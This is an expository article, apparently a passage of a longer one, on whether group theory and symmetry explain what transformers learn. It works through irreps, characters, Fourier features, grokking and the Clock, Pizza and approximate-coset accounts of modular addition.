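# Group theory and symmetry as explanations of what transformers learn

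## The mathematics of symmetry and the claim it is asked to support

Group theory is the branch of mathematics that studies symmetry, meaning the changes that leave a thing the same in some respect. Researchers examined a small neural network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that it used sines and cosines. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) then showed that this was one case of a method that works for any finite group, and that small networks trained on other groups also learn it. Some researchers take such results as a sign that group theory, along with geometry and symmetry more broadly, can explain what transformers (the networks behind today's language models) learn in general. How well the evidence supports that idea depends a good deal on which symmetry one means, because a trained network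 has several kinds that are easy to confuse.

### Taking a network apart

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but training sets the weights, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and cites the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, then testing the proposal and going back if it fails. By their standard, someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour,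 even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. An elegant mathematical description of a network would not meet this standard if it helped with none of these goals.

Splitting the network into parts is already hard. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features (directions in the network's internal activity that stand for something) and for circuits, which are features linked by weights. These parts may not match the steps a person would take. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which a person might do by carrying, but which a small transformer did by a Fourier method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Group theory looks attractive here because, for certain tasks, it lets researchers list, before examining the network, all the parts they might expect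 to find.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in an arithmetic task, numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a series of layers around a shared channel, the residual stream. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its own result back in. That result stays there unless a later layer removes it.

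Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the job of a head is to move information between positions. If x_j is the vector at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j

where A_ij is a number between 0 and 1 for how much position i draws on position j. The head computes A from the vectors themselves, by comparing a "query" from position i with a "key" from position j. So the choice of where to look is separate from the choice of what to copy, which the matrices W_V and W_O settle. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer moves nothing between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and multiplies by another matrix. At the end the unembedding turns the last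 vector into logits, one score for each possible answer, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations.

The models that researchers have understood best are much simpler than GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. The main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues used a network with no attention, consisting of an embedding for each of two inputs, one MLP layer, and an unembedding.

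### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

The integers modulo 7 are the numbers 0 to 6 under addition, with anything past 6 wrapping around, so that 5 + 4 = 2. The identity is 0. The inverse of 3 is 4, since 3 + 4 wraps around to 0. One can reach every element by adding 1 to itself often enough, which makes the group cyclic, and the order of the two numbers never matters, which makes it abelian. (The modular-addition network that Chughtai and colleagues start from used 113 in place of 7, and the mathematics is the same.)

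S3 is the group of the six permutations of three objects. One leaves them all in place, three swap two of them, and two move all three round in a cycle. The notation (12) means the swap of 1 and 2, and (123) means the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A product applies the right-hand permutation first, so (12)(23) = (123), but (23)(12) = (132), the cycle in the opposite direction. S3 is the smallest group in which the order in which elements are combined can change the result.

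A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset, which is a shifted copy of the subgroup. Cosets of the same subgroup, shifted from the same side, never partly overlap and all have the same size, so they divide the group into equal parts. Cosets are no use for the integers modulo 7, because 7 is prime and the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. S3 does have other subgroups. The identity and the two 3-cycles form a subgroup of three, whose other coset is the set of swaps. The identity and (12) form a subgroup of two, whose cosets depend on the side of the shift. Multiplying by (13) on the left gives {(13), (123)}, the permutations that send object 3 to place 1. Multiplying on the right gives {(13), (132)}, the permutations that send object 1 to place 3. Knowing which coset a permutation belongs to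 therefore gives partial information about it.

### Group elements as matrices

A group representation assigns to each group element g an invertible matrix ρ(g), in such a way that

ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b).

Combining elements turns into multiplying matrices. That is the reason the idea matters for neural networks, which have no built-in notion of a permutation and a great deal of machinery for arithmetic on vectors. (In machine learning the bare word "representation" usually means a network's internal activity, which is something else.)

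For the integers modulo 7, let ρ(a) rotate the plane by a/7 of a full turn. Its matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), with θ = 2πa/7. Rotating by 3/7 of a turn and then 5/7 gives 8/7, which is the same rotation as 1/7, just as 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Rotating by ka/7 of a turn also works for k = 2 or 3. The multiplier k is called the frequency, and frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat 3, 2 and 1 in mirror image.

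The obvious group representation of S3 lets each permutation shuffle the three entries of a vector. Every shuffle leaves vectors with three equal entries unchanged, and vectors whose entries sum to zero still sum to zero afterwards, so the representation splits into a one-dimensional part and a two-dimensional part that never mix. An irrep, short for irreducible representation, cannot be split this way, because the only subspaces that all its matrices map into themselves are the zero subspace and the whole space. *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) proves that every finite-dimensional complex representation of a finite group is a sum of irreps, so a list of a group's irreps is enough to describe all such representations.

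S3 has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every permutation to 1. The sign irrep sends the identity and the two 3-cycles to 1 and the swaps to −1. The third has dimension 2 and represents the permutations as symmetries of an equilateral triangle. If corners 1, 2 and 3 lie on a circle at 120°, 240° and 0°, then (12) is the reflection in the horizontal axis, which keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, and (123) is a rotation by 120°. The reflection maps only two lines through the center to themselves, the horizontal and the vertical. The rotation preserves neither, so the representation is irreducible. There is no fourth irrep, because the squared dimensions of a finite group's irreps add up to the number of its elements, and 1² + 1² + 2² = 6.

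That formula holds for matrices with complex entries, which causes some confusion about cyclic groups. A rotation of the plane maps no real line to itself, but it maps two complex lines to themselves. Over the complex numbers, each rotation plane of the integers modulo 7 therefore splits into two one-dimensional irreps. With the trivial irrep there are seven, of the form e^(2πika/7) for k = 0 to 6, and the squares of their dimensions add up to 7, as the formula requires. Networks compute with real numbers, so Chughtai and colleagues use the real irreps, and their account describes cyclic groups in terms of rotation planes.

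The character χ(g) of a group representation ρ is the trace of ρ(g), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The characters of the irreps of S3 are as follows.

| Irrep | Identity | Three swaps | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The bottom row contains the traces of the 2 × 2 matrices. The identity has trace 2, the reflection has trace 1 − 1 = 0, and the rotation has trace 2 cos 120° = −1. As a check, the trace of each shuffling matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place. These traces are 3, 1 and 0, which equal the top row plus the bottom row.

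MIT's *Summary of February 17 class* explains why a character keeps only the trace of each matrix. In a different coordinate system all the entries change, and one might no longer recognise a familiar group representation, but the trace stays the same. The same difficulty in recognising a representation arises inside a network, because nothing in training favours the coordinates used in textbooks. Characters of different irreps are also orthogonal, which means that multiplying two rows of the table entry by entry, weighting each column by the number of permutations in it, and adding the results gives zero. For the trivial and the two-dimensional irrep, the sum is 1·2 + 3·0 + 2·(−1) = 0. An observer can therefore measure how much of a network's output belongs to each irrep without counting any of it twice.

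### Fourier analysis, and what it does not prove

The discrete Fourier transform, which engineers use to break a signal into waves, is the same kind of splitting applied to functions on a cyclic group. A function f on the integers modulo 7 is just a list of seven numbers. The transform and its inverse are

f̂(k) = Σ_a f(a) e^(−2πika/7)

f(a) = (1/7) Σ_k f̂(k) e^(2πika/7)

and the waves in the lower formula are exactly the seven complex irreps. What singles them out is their behaviour under a shift. Replace f(a) by f(a + 1), and the wave with frequency k picks up the factor e^(2πik/7) while no other wave comes into it. An operation that moves every entry of the original list becomes seven separate multiplications. In real numbers the same splitting gives one constant and a cosine and a sine for each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, which again makes seven. When researchers speak of a Fourier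 feature in a network, they mean a direction or plane in its activations that varies as a sine or cosine of the input with a fixed period.

For a general finite group the entries of the irreps' matrices take the place of the waves. An irrep of dimension d has d² entries, and each entry is a function on the group. *Introduction to representation theory* shows that, in suitable coordinates, all these functions together form an orthogonal basis for the functions on the group. S3 gets 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 of them for its six elements. The transform now yields a matrix for every irrep:

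f̂(ρ) = Σ_g f(g) ρ(g⁻¹)

f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr(ρ(g) f̂(ρ))

Here |G| is the number of group elements, d_ρ is the dimension of the irrep, and tr is the trace. For the integers modulo 7, these reduce to the two formulas above.

Because the basis is complete, one can write any function on a group in terms of irreps, even a list of random numbers. Expanding a network's embedding in irreps therefore shows nothing on its own, but it is informative if only a few irreps suffice. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on the 120 permutations of five objects. Its embedding could have spread over 120 dimensions but kept almost entirely to 17, which belong to two irreps, and a random embedding would not do that.

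### Where a symmetry can sit

A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(g·x) = f(x). It is equivariant if the output transforms in a corresponding way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). On the integers modulo 7, the difference a − b is invariant under adding the same number to both a and b, and the sum a + b is equivariant under shifts of a, since adding 1 to a adds 1 to the sum.

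This vocabulary lets us distinguish four things that people call "the symmetry" of a network. One is task symmetry, which is group structure in the function the network has to learn. The addition table modulo 7 has this structure whether or not anyone builds a network to learn it, since each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

A weight symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. Elhage and colleagues, setting aside the normalisation steps in real transformers, give the example of rotating the residual stream. If every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves as before. Since the rotation can be by any angle, this is a continuous symmetry, of the kind physicists call a gauge symmetry. A network with random weights has it just as much as a trained one, so it is no evidence that the network has learned anything.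 It does mean that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are no more special than any other directions in it.

A data symmetry is a transformation that leaves the statistics of the training data unchanged, or nearly so. Suppose that how often two month names appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. Then replacing every month with the next would barely change these counts. The text would have an approximate symmetry of the integers modulo 12, even though the model was never given an arithmetic task.

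Finally, learned equivariance is a property of the function a network computes after training. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found it in networks with one hidden layer that take two group elements x and y and score every element z as a candidate for the product xy. The score depended, approximately, only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how z differs from xy and is the identity when they are equal. The architecture did not force this, as it does in what the field calls equivariant networks, whose designers build the symmetry in.

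Any of these can occur without the others. A network can memorise its training examples without learning any of the task's symmetry, even when that symmetry is perfect. Small networks trained on group tasks often go through such a phase before grokking, a late jump in test accuracy. In toy experiments, researchers draw the training examples from the group's multiplication table, so the symmetry of the task and the symmetry of the data are almost the same, and they cannot tell which of the two produced a result.

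### The general claim as an argument

Statements that symmetry explains what networks learn seldom come with their premises attached. One can reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. Networks that generalise on group tasks compute with irreps.
2. Training selects these solutions for reasons that one can state.
3. Natural data, text among them, contain symmetries that shape a model's activations.
4. Models calculate with the structures that result.
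5. So group theory can explain what networks learn in general.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few authors assert all of it. Most of the research concerns a single line, and a researcher can show that line to be true without accepting the conclusion.

The claim about irreps has the most direct support. In the method that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the character χ(abc⁻¹). A character takes its maximum value at the identity (2, against 0 and −1, in the bottom row of the table), so the right answer c = ab gets the top score. For the integers modulo 7, the score is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), which peaks at c = a + b. Researchers disagree, however, about what these networks do. Wu and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues interpret the same networks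 as working with cosets, and propose an account meant to unify the two interpretations. Researchers could therefore be right that a network contains irreps but wrong about its algorithm.

Wu and colleagues support the claim about training with a theorem by Morwani and colleagues on margins. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the best score of a wrong one, for weights of a given overall size. In a network with one hidden layer whose nonlinear function squares its input, the solution with the largest margin must match what Chughtai and colleagues observed. This gives an explicit but narrow reason for the claim, since the networks they had dissected used the ReLU instead of squaring.

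When the argument moves from tasks designed around a group to natural data, it needs separate evidence that a symmetric structure exists in the model's activations and that the model uses it. A circle of months in the activations, for example, might be a by-product of word statistics, with no later layer using it. To show that the model calculates with the circle, researchers have to alter it and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model were using the circle. They can do this by ablation, which removes part of the activations, or by patching, which replaces that part with the same part from another input.

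Extending the conclusion from small models to large ones requires an empirical assumption, the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai and colleagues say that if the hypothesis is false, the field should put its effort into automated methods that can interpret large models directly. They found compelling evidence against the strong form, on which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, because the irreps that a network learned, their number and the order in which they appeared all varied between training runs. Their results supported the weak form, on which models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. However, they compared only small networks, and every task was multiplication in a group. Weak universality of that sort would give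 reason to expect irreps in a language model only where the model is doing something like group multiplication, and experiments on language models are needed to find out how often that happens.

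## How small transformers add numbers that wrap around

The idea that networks compute with irreps came from research into why some small networks begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.

### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Every example was an equation a ∘ b = c in which each element had its own arbitrary token. The input therefore contained neither the digits of a number nor the way a permutation moves objects, so the network could learn about an element only from the equations that contain it. The researchers trained each network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

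In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy hardly moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They called this grokking. They left out weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Generalisation also took longer with less data. For the permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

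There were already hints of group theory. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. (Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 · 6 = 3² · 3³ = 3⁵ = 5.) Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is therefore addition modulo 96 with the elements renamed, and the two are the same task for a network whose inputs are arbitrary tokens. Consistent with this, networks needed about the same amount of data to learn subtraction and division modulo 97. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of trained networks, they sometimes found the numbers in modular addition arranged in a circle, and the permutations of five objects grouped into clusters that were cosets of a subgroup.

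However, the networks also generalised on an operation that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even, which is not a group operation. They never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. Grokking also occurs outside such arithmetic tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They traced the delay to how loss depends on the overall size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss typically follows an L-shaped curve and test loss a U-shaped one, so a network with large weights can fit its training examples and still generalise badly. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network.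 A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not evidence of symmetry, and connecting the two required finding out what a network computes after the jump.

### The algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. It had a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Its input was three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). It memorised the training pairs quickly, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

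For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b. This is the rotation plane of frequency k from the list of real irreps of a cyclic group. The network then has to find the point that belongs to a + b. The angle-addition identities give it:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

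sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both lines contain products of something that depends on a with something that depends on b, and the attention and MLP layers have to produce these products. The remaining step is easier. For each candidate answer c, the output weights form

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

and since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the weights can store them. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over a handful of frequencies. Apart from a factor of 2, each cosine is the character score that Chughtai and colleagues later used for groups in general.

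Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with frequency 1. The number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point that belongs to 2. The last step compares it with the points of all seven candidates.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
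| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

For a modulus of 7, one frequency is enough because the right answer scores well above the others. For a modulus of 113, the right answer scores 1 at frequency 1, but the candidates on either side of it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. A network with only this frequency could widen the gap only by multiplying all the scores by a large factor, which would require large weights, and weight decay penalises those.

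Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, these are the candidates 8 away from the right answer, which also score 0.998 because 14 · 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. Adding a second frequency helps because its near misses are elsewhere. At frequency 35, a candidate 8 away scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel, while the right answer gets 1 + 1 = 2. Some wrong answers still score high at both frequencies. A candidate 16 away scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, so lowering its total takes a third frequency, such as 52, where its score is clearly negative. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the candidate 8 away gets about 1.4 in total and the right answer gets 5.

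### Finding the algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to the embedding matrix and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. They called the five that mattered in later layers the key frequencies.

The products begin to form in the attention layer. At the equals sign, a head divides its attention between a and b. The share going to a was almost exactly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, all at one frequency. The information the head copies from each position also consists of waves, so weighting it by these shares multiplies one wave by another. Two of the four heads worked this way. The shares of the other two added up to about one, so together they passed on enlarged embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay had kept the embeddings small and that these heads compensated for this.

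A degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency approximated 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well, explaining over 85% of the variance. The map from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The activations along these directions followed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained more than 90% of the variance.

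Ablation gives better evidence that the network uses these waves. Loss measures how little probability a network gives to the right answer, and the intact network had a test loss of 2.4 · 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. In the MLP, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, but removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 for a network that gives every answer the same probability.

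The evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but it has gaps. A weighted sum of five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, and 79 neurons fell short of the threshold for a good fit. Describing a neuron as approximately a polynomial of degree two also does not explain how a ReLU produces products.

### Whether the change is sudden inside the network

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two progress measures to track how much of it was present earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits are limited to a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as soon as these waves can solve the task, even if the rest of the network's output still obscures them. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the logits. It stays low while the network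 answers from memory, which depends little on any particular frequency, and rises as the network comes to rely on the Fourier algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised the training pairs, and training loss and excluded loss fell together. From then until epoch 9,400, in a phase they call circuit formation, training loss and test loss both stayed flat. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually changing how it answered the training pairs. Test loss fell only in the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when the network lost its memorised answers.

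So the algorithm was largely in place before test accuracy jumped, and nothing inside the network corresponds to a moment of discovery. The circuit grew gradually, but the memorised answers disappeared fairly abruptly during cleanup, when the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and the weights quickly became sparser in their frequencies.

Events seem to happen in this order because both solutions fit the training pairs, but the Fourier solution does so with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. In this setup Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. However, the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the optimiser, which often accompany grokking in such runs, can have a similar effect to weight decay. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*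 (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues used the idea of two competing circuits to predict "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised falls back into memorising, and "semi-grokking", where it generalises late and only in part. They then observed both.

Networks can learn the algorithm without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised at once, as they did with a modulus of 401 and 30% of the pairs. Of these networks, the ones they examined used the same Fourier method. Networks trained on 20% or less of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs.

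Restricted and excluded loss are hard to use as warning signals because researchers have to take the finished network apart to learn its key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues note that one could compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, but they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure that needs no list of frequencies. It averages each hidden feature over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum, then calculates the share of the feature's variation that remains. If a feature depends only on a + b, the share is 1. Researchers can use this "Fourier fraction" at any stage of training, but they must already know that the answer depends on a + b, and they would seldom have equivalent knowledge about a language model.

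### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that some networks do modular addition differently from the Fourier algorithm, which had seemed the obvious solution. The paper named that algorithm the Clock because it does what people do when they read a clock. The researchers trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, so its heads could not multiply. Both reached full accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles.

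A transformer with fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, which amounts to taking the midpoint between two points on the circle. The midpoint turns out to be useful:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

Its direction therefore depends on a + b, except that it points the opposite way when the common factor is negative. For example, 5 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoints of these two pairs lie on the same line through the center of the circle, but on opposite sides of the center. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. To give the right answer, the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, regardless of which side of the center it falls on.

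An absolute value ignores the side, and two ReLUs are enough to make one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network also has to double the angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). For this it can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. The resulting logit is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's formula with an extra factor. That factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 7 with frequency 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 where the Clock would give it 1, and the right answer to 0 + 3 scores only 0.22. The scores of the wrong answers shrink in proportion, so the right answer stays on top, but by much less. If two inputs lay exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint would be the center and the network would have nothing to go on. With an odd modulus this never quite happens, and a second circle with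 another frequency places the same pair differently.

The extra factor makes it possible to tell the two circuits apart from outside. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation, a ratio they call distance irrelevance. It was 0.17 for the transformer with fixed attention, whose logits thus depended mainly on the difference, and 0.85 for the standard one. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses are the same in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock. Their measured similarity was 99% for fixed attention and 33% for the standard transformer. The researchers then replaced the fixed-attention transformer's embeddings with a version that contained a single circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance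 in the resulting logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The transformer's accuracy fell to 33% with one circle, with the failures at particular values of a − b, and was 91% with three.

The next experiments varied attention continuously between fixed and standard. Runs with weak attention mostly produced Pizzas and runs with strong attention mostly produced Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a Clock. Near the boundary, a network might use one circuit on some circles and the other on the rest.

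Most of the networks in the same work fitted neither description neatly, a result that has drawn less notice. Among the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that counted as circular, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The tidy circles in the published pictures therefore come from a minority of the runs. In the other networks, the leading components of the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. Their strict test for circularity required the four leading components to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed several frequencies in one component would fail it while still using Fourier features.

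### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of deeper networks are all versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number c between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, then c must be 10, because 91 = 7 · 13 and only one number in that range meets both conditions. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number that belongs to both cosets.

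A cosine wave can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value on all members of a coset such as {0, 6, 12, …, 60}. This is impossible modulo 67, which is prime, but the cosine still almost repeats every six numbers, so its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are similar and slowly drift apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, the network uses several frequencies, finds an approximate coset containing the answer for each one, and adds up the evidence. The right answer is the only number near the middle of all these approximate cosets.

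This picture comes with a prediction about numbers of frequencies. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies for a modulus n. Its logit for the right answer is then m, if all frequencies have equal weight. McCracken and colleagues prove that with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer trails by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a network needs four frequencies to have a 50% chance of a lead equal to a tenth of the maximum (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1). The networks of Nanda and colleagues learned about that many. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, so very large moduli need only a few more. In experiments, the number of frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs closely followed a logarithm for both prime and composite moduli.

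In networks with one to four layers, they also fitted each first-layer neuron's input with the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. The fit was very good in both MLPs and transformers, and over a wide range of training settings they could replace the neurons with their fits without losing accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add terms in *a* + *b* to fit the neurons. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

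An MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding is an exception, because it learns all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. With a trainable embedding or another layer, it learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

### At what level the algorithm is the same

The way a ReLU layer multiplies may show what Clocks and Pizzas have in common. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random phase shifts. The neuron applies the ReLU to this sum and contributes to the logit of c with weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The probability that this network adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

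The reason is easiest to see with a neuron that squares its input. The square contains the product 2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂), which equals

cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its output weight and averaging over all phases leaves ½ cos(w(a+b−c)), because every other term averages to zero. No single neuron computes the right score. Each adds a lot of noise, which cancels across neurons with different phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained two-layer networks meet the conditions for this cancellation, with phases spread evenly within each frequency and neurons of similar strength. Explaining why each neuron settles on a single frequency requires studying training.

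With a ReLU instead of the square, the same average is still a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), the Clock's formula, even though this network has no attention. If a network adds the embeddings of a and b before the MLP, each neuron responds to both inputs in the same way, so its two phases are always equal. The average then becomes a multiple of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), the Pizza's formula. One kind of neuron can produce either pattern of logits, depending on whether its two phases vary separately. This supports McCracken and colleagues, whose model of a neuron allows a separate shift for each input.

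Whether the networks learn the same algorithm depends on how detailed the comparison is. Nearly all the networks that researchers have examined closely turn each number into waves at some set of frequencies, combine waves of equal frequency, and add up the results. The frequencies differ from run to run, and the steps differ between architectures. For example, a standard transformer multiplies in its attention heads, which a transformer with fixed attention cannot do.

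The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes this shared part, but how much it adds seems open to question. The definition of an approximate coset sets no limit on the length of the run of numbers, so the 33 of 67 numbers on which a cosine modulo 67 is positive count as one approximate coset. The theorem that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets assumes that the neurons are waves, and the result follows almost automatically from that assumption. The wave shape itself, the logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets are the claims worth relying on, because they could have turned out false.

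This level of description also loses some of the power to predict behaviour that Sharkey and colleagues ask of an explanation. Knowing that a network is a Pizza is enough to predict for which sums its output will be least confident, but knowing only that it intersects approximate cosets is not. A Clock also intersects approximate cosets, yet it treats all differences a − b alike. McCracken and colleagues tested only cyclic groups, but they conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any finite group, in keeping with an account of permutation groups in terms of exact cosets.

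### How well the result has held up

Work from 2026 suggests that the Fourier result is robust within modular addition, and that it is harder to get networks to generalise than to find waves in the ones that do.

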